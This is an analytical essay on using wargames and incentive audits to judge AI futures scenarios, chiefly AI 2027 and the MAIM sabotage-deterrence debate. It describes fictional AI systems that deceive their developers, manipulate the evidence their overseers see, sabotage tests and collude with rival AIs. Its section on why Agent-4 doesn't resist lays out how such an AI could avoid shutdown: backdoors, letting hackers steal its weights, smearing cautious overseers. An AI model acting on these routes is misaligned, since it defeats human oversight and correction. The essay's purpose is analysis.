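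Experiments can also cast doubt on a factor that an author considers decisive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which every player had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's military and intelligence use of AI, and observed no effect on strategy. The players may not have cared, or the games may have been too few to reveal a modest effect. Either way, if a plot depends on one state learning how far its rival has adopted AI, the author should explain why the first state's leaders would respond.

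### Officials and students

From 1958 to 1972, senior American officials played crisis games in which they could order nuclear strikes. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of these games to find out why the players held back. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve of the 26 games, a lack of military need in nine, damage to their reputation in eight and ethics in only three.

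Ludvik disputes about a quarter of the classifications. He also complains that the scenario descriptions are too brief to show whether restraint was surprising. One is only "Poland crisis", which might have involved no fighting between the Soviet Union and NATO.

The reasons for restraint matter because they suggest when it would end. If leaders hold back mainly out of fear of retaliation, a weapon that prevents retaliation should make them bolder. In the cyber game, only teams with such a weapon used nuclear weapons. This pattern fits fear of retaliation at least as well as the strong nuclear taboo that Schneider and colleagues credit for the restraint they saw. In an AI scenario, a state that complies only because it fears being caught may likewise stop once it finds a better way to hide.

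Ludvik reports that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Games with students may therefore exaggerate how readily leaders escalate. Yet most of the people in Green's role-plays were students, and their decisions often matched those of real managers and negotiators. Choosing people to suit their roles also made little difference. In the steel company's case, eight groups gave the senior roles to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, as did five of the other nine.

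One explanation is that students already know roughly how people behave in a pay dispute but have no experience of anything like ordering a nuclear strike. A secret AI project that might start a war seems closer to the nuclear case, which is a reason to seek former officials for the states' roles. Government experience would be less useful for playing the AI system.

### Biases among the players

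Because nobody dies in a wargame or goes to prison afterwards, players could be more reckless than real leaders, which could lead organisers to overestimate cheating. But players still show much of the restraint that real leaders would. In the more dangerous of the two cyber scenarios, 81% of teams put nuclear forces on alert but only 9% used them, and one player reported being removed as head of state for pushing to use them. Taking part in person may help people to treat decisions seriously. RAND's analysts rarely discussed the ethics of nuclear war in the 1950s, but according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), people made moral judgements when they played its social scientists' Cold War Game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found players more engaged and more inventive in person than online. Organisers can also give players some personal stake by having them defend their decisions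 to former officials after the game.

Short games leave little time to negotiate, which probably makes agreements look harder to reach than they are. In the nurses' dispute, Green formed two groups from people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. They talked for an hour and a half, longer than the others, and still had no agreement when he stopped them. When asked where they were heading, both groups named the settlement that the real parties had reached. Two groups are not much evidence, but organisers of hurried games may be recording some slow agreements as failures. They can give some groups twice as long and compare the results.

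People who give up an afternoon for a game usually want to do something in it, which favours attacks and secret projects over waiting. A briefing can strengthen this tendency by drawing attention to a particular option. In the second cyber scenario, at least 82% of teams with an exploit used it, and just over 30% of the teams without one wrote it into their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to players' confidence in cyber weapons. The handouts may also have given these teams the idea, because each received a slide saying that it had no access to the neighbour's nuclear command system. To measure the problem, organisers can hand out several capabilities, including some that are useless in the crisis, and count how often players use the useless ones. But players don't always take up an option that a game promotes. Ludvik quotes the record of a game in which officials saw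 no good use for small nuclear weapons, even though the designers had tried to make them attractive.

Mirror imaging can affect players as well as auditors. In the cyber game, many teams dwelt on a port in the disputed region that appeared only in their briefing booklets. The Americans in particular struggled to understand why a state would fight for the region if it had no strategic value. Western players might also underrate how much State B resents foreign inspectors, and so expect it to accept terms its leaders would find humiliating. The difficulty can arise even within one country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. The best remedy is to recruit people from the country concerned, or people who have worked closely with its government, and compare their decisions with those of other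 groups.

Players may also follow a plot they recognise, so organisers need to find out who recognises it. Green disguised British Steel's identity and asked participants whether they recognised the conflicts. He excluded one game theorist who recognised the artists' protest. Schneider and colleagues generally advertised their game as an "international crisis" so that players would not arrive expecting cyberattacks. They also asked players which real country they had in mind. Most had thought of one, but the answers ranged from Kuwait to Venezuela, so no single real conflict was guiding play. After a game of the slowdown, organisers could ask who had read *AI 2027* and check whether those players played differently.

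### Biases among the organisers

A sponsor may reject a result that contradicts what it already believes. Green describes how Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives role-play the managers of rival generators before the government reorganised the market. The simulated managers behaved so differently from what the executives thought sensible that the executives ignored the forecast. A company manager later said that the role-play had "foretold the future" and that they had suffered for ignoring it. Sponsors can also influence a game during play, as critics alleged of the US military's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002. As a safeguard, the sponsor can write down beforehand which result would change its mind, then let someone else make the rulings.

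Designers and facilitators decide what a game's world contains, so their beliefs can affect the game in less obvious ways. *Politically unthinkable* examines Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike and argues that scenarios of nuclear use should include the political obstacles that leaders face in real crises. Without these obstacles, an attack looks easier than it would be. An AI game without courts, parliaments or allies could likewise make cheating look too easy. Schneider and colleagues avoided biased rulings by having no adjudication, but a game needs it if players are to face the consequences of their moves. Organisers could instead assign groups at random to facilitators who disagree about AI risk. If cheating succeeds much more often under one facilitator than another, the organisers will know that the rulings are part of the reason.

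Dramatic games are also more likely to be published. If each game has a 10% chance of ending in a dramatic betrayal, ten games will include at least one about 65% of the time, and an organiser who describes only that game will mislead readers. Organisers can prevent much of this by announcing in advance how many games they will run and what they will count, then publishing every result. Schneider and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers can check how they classified the teams' plans.

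### Comparing games with events

A wargame can feel much like a real crisis and still end differently. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik considers the remark, which Pauly quotes, perhaps the best illustration of how realistic wargames can be, but McNaughton was comparing the experience of the games with that of the crisis, not their outcomes.

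In the wargame Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Events in 2026 allow a rough check on that result. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had already paused training of its latest models that month, according to the Associated Press. ETV Bharat reported that Meta had also delayed a model over safety concerns.

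These decisions show that firms in a close race sometimes wait, so an author can no longer cite the game to argue that competition always makes waiting impossible. They also suggest what the game may leave out. A real firm can keep selling its earlier models while it fixes a new one, and it has to consider how its board, customers and regulators would react if a system it knew was faulty caused harm. It also expects to be in business the following year, whereas players know the session is about to end.

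The shelved release doesn't refute the finding, because the players faced a different decision. They were about to deploy a system that could transform society and win the game, and a team that waited might have lost everything. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it risked some sales and part of its lead by holding back the next version. It also acted after a summer of public incidents involving its AI agents, and may have been worried about lawsuits or regulation as well as safety. An author who uses the case to justify a voluntary delay should say whether the firm in the story is under similar scrutiny.

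Even if the decisions in the game and in reality were the same, one real delay would also be compatible with the game's results. If each game had a 5% chance of a delay, 43 games would pass without one about 11% of the time.

The designers could use the shelved release to test the game. Players would run a firm that already sells a strong model, receive a worrying test report on its successor, and decide whether to release the new model with several turns still to play. If no team waited, the game probably exaggerates firms' haste, at least for ordinary releases. If some teams waited here but none did when the whole race was at stake, the original finding would deserve more confidence. The designers would need to disguise the firm, as Green disguised British Steel, so that players who follow the news did not just repeat what OpenAI had done.

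## The actors' incentives in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so both an audit and a wargame can help judge it. The main actors are OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field; DeepCent, its Chinese rival; the American and Chinese governments; and the AI systems the companies build.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. The US president responds with tighter security and cyberattacks on DeepCent. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly works against the company. Researchers notice warning signs, and someone leaks their memo to the press. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether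 to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 makes a pact with its Chinese counterpart, and the system they create kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds safer systems. The last of these, Safer-4, makes a deal with a Chinese AI that is betraying China.

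The table audits nine decisions, using the same three verdicts as the audit of the ten-year slowdown.

| Actor and scripted action | Strongest alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | Steal the weaker Agent-1 earlier | Best |
| China holds back as it falls behind | Cut off Taiwan's chips | Close |
| The president leaves OpenBrain to run itself until October | Put officials in its management in February | Close |
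| The president refuses China's concessions (race ending) | Accept a pause | Best, given what he believes |
| The committee keeps using Agent-4 (race ending) | Slow down and give OpenBrain its rivals' computing power | Dominated |
| Rival firms give up their projects for a share of control (slowdown ending) | Merge with each other | Close |
| Agent-4 lets people restrict it (slowdown ending) | Let Chinese hackers steal a copy | Dominated |
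| The committee uses its power for the public (slowdown ending) | Keep the power for itself | Close |
| The AI systems build a joint successor (both endings) | Break the deal partway through | Close |

### China's theft and China's restraint

Chinese leaders expect to manage only one theft, because OpenBrain would improve its security afterwards. In mid-2026 they could take Agent-1, which makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, but they wait for Agent-2, which triples its speed. The theft does China little harm, since DeepCent has already cut its main site off from outside networks and the retaliatory American cyberattacks do no serious damage. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and weaker algorithms, so it has no better way to stay in the race.

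China's later restraint is harder to explain. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, and both governments believe that a small lead in AI could be decisive in a war. Hawks in Beijing want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC produces over 80% of American AI chips. In the slowdown ending, according to the AI Futures Project, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. The talks fail because neither side wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the verification, but those reasons don't explain why China then doesn't go to war.

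The scenario's own figures suggest that China's restraint towards Taiwan depends on very fast AI progress. The world's stock of AI chips doubles in about a year. If China attacked Taiwan and cut off four-fifths of America's new chips for three months, American computing power would end up only about 13% lower than otherwise, which is too little to decide a race that will be over within months. But AI 2027 says that the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. If the cut-off lasted three years, American computing power would end up 70% lower, assuming that nobody built replacement factories, and attacking Taiwan would be much more tempting. The argument covers only Taiwan, since an attack on the data centres themselves would take effect at once.

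### Washington's two refusals

In February 2027, a White House memo sets out the president's options, from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers from the technology industry warn against nationalisation, so he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that nobody else steps in because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Only about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do.

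This is a reasonable explanation for Congress, but the president does know what Agent-2 can do, and he has just learned that China has stolen it. He also could have done something milder than nationalisation in February by expanding the same defence contract to create the Oversight Committee, as he does in October. He had less reason to do it in February, because nobody had evidence that the AI was working against the company. A president who underestimates how fast AI will improve could easily make this mistake, and AI 2027 makes clear that most people in government do.

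The second refusal comes in the race ending. By November, Chinese researchers have convinced their leader that advanced AI may be uncontrollable, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he rejects the offer.

Suppose he values an American victory at 100, a pause on China's terms at 80 and an AI takeover at 0. If he is sure that racing leads to either victory or takeover, he should refuse the pause only if he thinks the chance of a takeover is below 20%. He is confident, despite four of the committee's ten members having wanted to slow down a month earlier, because Agent-5 arranges the evidence the committee sees. His refusal is therefore a best response to false information. One session of the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, with an unusually worried and capable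 China, went the same way because China had little to offer a United States that was ahead and unconcerned.

### The option the committee overlooks

Before the vote, the committee hears that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotages DeepCent or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The White House drew up a plan for a third option in August, but nobody mentions it. The government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to hand the trailing American companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

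In the slowdown ending, the president does this in November. By then, OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4, which makes AI research 70 times faster, with a system that makes it only 20 times faster. DeepCent catches up by December, but the extra computing power has put OpenBrain back in front by February. The United States therefore loses its lead for only a couple of months by slowing down, and a committee that took the warning at all seriously should have accepted that.

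AI 2027 says that OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced by quick fixes, but it would be stronger if it also explained why everyone forgets the August plan. For example, OpenBrain's executives might not want to share control with their rivals. The government might also fear what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted.

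### Rivals and allies

In July 2027, the trailing American companies push for rules that would slow OpenBrain. This is in their interest, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. In the slowdown ending, the trailing companies give up their projects in return for concessions, including a place in OpenBrain's project. Kokotajlo and Lifland had suggested that the government might win over the chief executives in this way.

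A company many months behind might well accept, but one only a month behind would have more to lose and could join forces with another to overtake OpenBrain. David Abecassis, who gave early feedback on *AI 2027*, wrote an alternate branch of the story. A later scenario, whose writers worked with the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are each a month behind. The rivals merge after the leak, the government has their AI test Agent-4, and the president transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. Who ends up in control therefore depends partly on the size of OpenBrain's lead, which *AI 2027* puts at three to nine months.

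America's allies have weaker options. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it doesn't count use within the company as deployment, so the British government isn't told about models used only internally. In October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, but these achieve nothing in the race ending. They could threaten to withhold the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes and the most advanced chip factories need, but this would take even longer to work than cutting off Taiwan.

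### Why Agent-4 doesn't resist

Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, but in the slowdown ending it lets people lock the shared memory its copies use to coordinate, and later lets them shut Agent-4 down. One reader asked why it hadn't planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or spread damaging information about the committee members who favoured caution.

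One AI 2027 author called this the best objection they had received so far and offered several replies. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. The committee might lock the memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. Escaping would be very risky. If Agent-4 did win through politics, the result would be the scenario's race ending, so that part of the objection is about how likely the slowdown ending is. The author added that players had tried none of these moves in the wargames, perhaps for lack of imagination.

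As the reader pointed out, the reply about secrecy is weak because people would have to plan, write and test the lock on systems that Agent-4 protects. Escape is risky, but so is waiting for a vote that may end in a shutdown. Letting Chinese hackers steal the weights looks safer than either, since the hackers already want them and Agent-4 could deny having helped. In the later scenario, Agent-4 does this, and its copy then allies with DeepCent's AI.

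It makes sense that this problem appears in the slowdown ending, which Kokotajlo and Lifland say was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. An auditor short of time should look first at the parts of a scenario where the writers had to steer events toward a particular outcome.

### What the committee does with its power

The slowdown ending also depends on the committee using a superintelligent AI for other people's benefit. In a short summary, the AI Futures Project writes that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

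Some of the people involved fantasise about taking over. The scenario gives them several reasons to hold back: their allies might lose their nerve, the AI might betray them, and committee members can read the logs of one another's conversations with it. These reasons may deter a member acting alone, but they are much less effective against the committee as a whole, because the plotters would be the ones reading the logs.

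When an election approaches, the committee agrees to give both major parties equal access to the AI's advice. According to *AI 2027*, it does so partly out of idealism and partly because a member might go public. The risk of exposure is an incentive, and it works as long as at least one member would speak out and the public could still act. The idealism is an assumption about who is on the committee. A government that chose members for their loyalty would remove both safeguards.

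### The bargain between the AI systems

In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. Safer-4 is more powerful, so it gets most of them. In the race ending, two AI systems with goals their makers never intended reach a similar bargain. The parties don't trust each other in either case, so they build a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the deal. Both countries then gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

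The replacement is meant to make cheating hopeless. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a side that breaks the deal when 30% of the chips have been replaced. That side would have to fight its own replacement chips as well as everything the other side has.

However, if strength depends on the number of chips, converting 30% of them isn't enough to protect the weaker side. After the consolidation, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. If DeepCent's chips count as 1 unit and each side converts 30%, the Americans would have 3.5 units that still obeyed them, against 1.5 converted units of their own and the 1 Chinese unit. They would outnumber their opponents until 40% of the chips on each side had been converted. In general, if the stronger side has *a* times as many chips, each side must convert a share of at least (*a* − 1)/(2*a*) for the deal to protect the weaker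 side in this way.

AI 2027 suggests replacing the most important chips first, which would help. DeepCent-2 could also ask the Americans to convert their chips before China does. It might accept some danger anyway, because without a deal it would face a stronger opponent. The bargain also assumes that each AI can verify what Consensus-1 will value, which nobody can do with today's systems.

In June, China's leaders refuse to let the Americans examine DeepCent-2, but in July they agree to replace their chips with jointly designed ones because DeepCent-2 assures them that the treaty is sound. They could have insisted on advice from people or systems that DeepCent-2 couldn't influence. They did ask older models to run tests, but DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests.

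### The authors' tabletop exercise

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the exercise, which the team has run over 30 times. It takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 players. Participants have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The wargame begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point where its predictions are anywhere close to robust. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

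Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* project guided the game. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027* whatever the players decided.

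Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival before doing what was right for humanity. In sessions like this, the AI's goals can match what the developers wanted, differ from it, or mix the two. Adler notes that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. In another session, the AI sought power but accepted some ethical limits. The companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

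Drawing the AI's goals at random stops its player from always choosing to be the villain, but the odds used in the draw affect how often each ending occurs. Suppose the AI takes over in 80% of games when its goals are bad and 10% when they are good. If both kinds are equally likely, it takes over in 45% of games. If only one draw in five gives it bad goals, it takes over in 24%, even though everyone plays the same way. Organisers should therefore report the endings separately for each kind of goal.

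The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence and that every run includes cyberattacks. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. In some runs, governments fail to act and the leading company gains power at their expense. Some runs include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. In one session, missiles destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan more important because each month's new chips became a larger share of the chips that remained. The calculation that made an attack on Taiwan look pointless assumed that the existing chips would survive.

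One participant wished the game had responded more accurately to creative strategies, which the facilitator had to judge quickly. This limitation matters most for the person playing the AI, whose best moves may be ones nobody in the room knows how to assess.

### A source that can't also be a check

Most of the exercises, about 25, informed the text of *AI 2027*. If players kept refusing treaties and the scenario included a refusal for that reason, the exercises and the scenario together would provide only one piece of evidence that governments would refuse.

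The players have no control over some of the decisions in the scenario. The theft and the president's choice in February come before the exercise starts, and the speed of AI progress is fixed. A run in which Congress has no time to act is weak evidence of whether Congress would act, because the designers decided how much time it had.

A wargame that contradicts the scenario is more useful than one that matches it. Neither published ending includes an invasion of Taiwan, but players have sometimes chosen one, so not everyone in China's place would show the same restraint. Agent-4 escapes in neither the wargames nor the story, but this agreement is poor support for that part of the story, since the players and the writers may have overlooked the same options.

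A more independent test would use facilitators from another team and players who hadn't read *AI 2027*. It would start before the theft and allow slower AI progress in some runs. A computer security specialist should play the AI, because the moves the reader suggested mostly involve breaking into networks or letting someone else do so.

### The scenario and events up to late 2026

The largest decisions in *AI 2027* are set at dates that are still in the future, so events so far can test only its general picture of the actors. The scenario's president listens to technology executives who oppose government control. X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026) describes a similar episode. On 21 May 2026, Donald Trump cancelled an order on AI safety hours before he was due to sign it, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks intervened.

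The scenario's officials also take AI more seriously once they see what a new model can do. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model had led American officials to reconsider AI safety, which they had all but sneered at a year earlier. The two reports fit the scenario's government, which becomes worried but still hesitates to restrain its companies.

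The evidence on firms is more mixed. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits the scenario, in which OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 from the public while using it for research. OpenAI's pause in training its latest models is closer to the slowdown that the committee rejects in the race ending. But OpenAI was responding to incidents that had already happened, while the committee has only circumstantial evidence. The pause therefore suggests that a leading firm may stop for a while after visible harm, but it doesn't suggest that a firm would stop because of a worrying memo.

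The scenario may also have changed the behaviour it predicts. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the White House intervenes earlier than the president does in the story, the scenario may have been wrong about the administration's incentives, or its warning may have given the administration a reason to act.

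## Would a rival sabotage the leader?

In *AI 2027*, China considers war as it falls behind but never starts one. Other scenarios depend even more heavily on the loser's restraint. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that a US-led coalition must therefore build it first. Once the coalition is clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference, and in return China would accept limits on the spread of the technology.

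The offer would come just when China had most to gain from sabotaging the leading project. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger, and the offer is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have to trust a promise that an all-powerful United States no longer needed to keep. China would also have time to act, since Aschenbrenner expects vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

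Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's best response is to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds. If the leader keeps control of a superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone may die. Since each state can foresee the sabotage, each holds back its own project. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

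Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A commenter defending MAIM replied that it is both, arguing that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and have reason to threaten to do so, and that they should also work to keep those projects vulnerable. The recommendation is harder to defend, because it requires the leader to prefer staying vulnerable.

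### The standoff as a game

The sequence has three decisions and one chance event:

```
Leader: make a bid for superintelligence?
|-- No:  the balance of power holds
`-- Yes: does the rival notice in time?
    |-- No:  the leader finishes
    `-- Yes: Rival: sabotage the project?
        |-- No:  the leader finishes
        `-- Yes: Leader: retaliate?
            |-- No:  the project is set back
            `-- Yes: both states risk war
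```

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. They include a red line the rival can monitor, a credible threat, and consequences that outweigh the leader's gains. The table applies similar conditions to each decision in the tree.

| Decision needed for MAIM | What the actor must see | What it must be able to do | What it must prefer |
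|---|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | Which projects would provoke sabotage | Restrain its own companies | A balance of power to a gamble on finishing first |
| Rival sabotages if the leader doesn't hold back | That the leader has crossed the line, while there is still time | Set the project back far enough to matter | The risk of war to the risk of domination |
| Leader accepts the loss | That fighting would cost more than the project | Keep the crisis from escalating | A setback to a war |

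If every entry holds, the leader never makes its bid, so the rival never has to attack. People do at least think of attacking, since losing teams often attacked the leader in Intelligence Rising and American players argued for sabotage in RAND's Cyber Surprise.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters the leader depends on how much the leader would lose from it. Suppose the leader values a balance of power at 60, finishing the project at 80 (allowing for the chance of losing control) and a sabotaged project at 40. If *q* is the chance that the rival notices the project and succeeds in sabotaging it, trying to finish has an expected value of 80 − 40*q*, so the leader holds back when *q* is above one half.

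Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting a programme as by having it sabotaged. In that case a sabotaged project is also worth 60, a bid is worth 80 − 20*q*, and the leader should bid unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The objection seems too strong, because a leader that holds back under MAIM expects its rival to do the same, whereas one whose project is sabotaged may fall behind.

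MIRI reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not stop them. Even the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. A delay may not deter a state that hopes for permanent security, so the rival would have to threaten things other than AI projects, which is much more likely to lead to war.

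Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threats are useful even if the leader presses on. The leader has to spend resources on protection and may choose less alarming lines of research. If it ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn how determined it is. These are real benefits, but the result is a slower and more hostile race rather than a standoff in which nobody makes a bid.

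### Hiding or dispersing the project

A leader can lower *q* by making its project harder to find or harder to damage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that future projects might use hidden sites or spread their computing across many places. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and improving it would take time and effort that the leader needs for the race.

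This answer is good as long as frontier projects look as they do now. The commenter who defended the paper accepted that they might change, and suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised anyway. But the leader would have the most to gain by breaking such an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

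Some RAND analysts recommend steps that MAIM's supporters want states to avoid. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also disperse, conceal and protect its own programmes and keep the ability to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

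Resilience stops a rival from sabotaging the leader, but the rival still fears domination. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's systems. Mazarr avoids this problem only if he is right that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which gives one state absolute power. A rival that expects to keep up, or at least to survive, has much less reason to attack.

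### Moving before the rival can respond

The paper's supporters draw the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI objects that a recursion might happen too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. It also warns that AI takes over research gradually, so a leader could approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

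Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that proves wrong, better monitoring would let states enforce an earlier line. They also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise, since laws use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people, and governments can clarify in talks what they would tolerate.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states could get better monitoring by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a rival needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification. Espionage would solve the problem if spies could tell AI-assisted research from fully automated research, but that may be hard even for someone inside the company.

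MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A rival could then detect a breach more easily and would have longer to respond. But the leader would have to give up useful AI as well as dangerous AI, so holding back would be worth less to it. In the example above, if an early line cut the value of holding back from 60 to 50, *q* would have to reach three-quarters before the leader complied.

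### Making sabotage too costly

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the leader may be able to deter the sabotage. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

The risk of retaliation a rival would accept depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose the rival values stopping the project without retaliation at 80, and severe retaliation at −120. The table shows the highest chance of retaliation at which sabotage would still be better for the rival than waiting.

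| What the rival expects if the leader finishes | Sabotage sure to work | Sabotage has an even chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| Domination or destruction (worth 0) | 40% | 25% |
| A tolerable second place (worth 60) | 10% | 5% |

On these invented numbers, the rival's view of second place matters more than whether the sabotage would work. Aschenbrenner's offer could help by improving that view. If China valued his terms at 60 and trusted them completely, even a modest risk of retaliation would deter it from sabotage. If it thought the United States was as likely to break its word and dominate China as to keep it, the terms would be worth 30. China would then risk up to a 25% chance of retaliation, assuming its sabotage was sure to work. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any such assurance would comfort a rival.

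They also reply to Wildeford and Delaney that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. This is true of the rival's threat, since the rival would act before the leader had attacked anyone, and a leader can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But the leader could still threaten to hit back. The saboteur would benefit if the attack were hard to trace, although in a race between two states the leader might retaliate without proof.

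To show that vague red lines can deter, Hendrycks and Khoja cite American generals who have suggested a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This example also weakens their case, because if the threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too.

Their better answer is the escalation ladder. A rival could begin with small, covert disruptions that hardly justify a war, and go further only if the leader ignored them. But the steps least likely to provoke retaliation will often do the least to stop the project. The leader may also not want a war after losing a data centre, which weakens its threat to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney therefore describe an alternative in which the United States commits beforehand to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

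### Striking too early by mistake

A rival that waits until it is certain the leader is about to finish may act too late. Suppose the rival values the existing balance at 100 and sabotage that is sure to work at 60, after allowing for a 10% chance of retaliation. If it must decide now, it does better to strike when it thinks the chance that the leader is about to finish is above 40%. It could therefore attack a leader that is probably not about to finish. It would have more reason to wait if it could safely look again in a month.

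Mazarr quotes an earlier essay, written with Rehman and Karl Mueller, which warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, Kreps similarly argues that ambiguity before AGI makes miscalculation more likely.

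Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed the doctrine, and that agreed red lines and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They are right about the motive, but keeping both sides' projects exposed, as MAIM requires, also makes an early strike more likely to work. Whether MAIM reduces mistakes on balance depends on whether inspections begin before a crisis.

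### Sabotage that never stops

Both sides may also sabotage each other routinely while continuing to race. MIRI reports that this was common in tabletop exercises, including the one for *AI 2027*. Sabotage slowed the projects, but Abecassis had not seen it halt them. These exercises are weak evidence about real sabotage, because their organisers decide how well sabotage works.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model that treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round the states sabotage each other. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent the race, whereas in this model both states carry it out and end up worse off. Root then adds powerful new weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated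 play. Each makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which often helps cooperation.

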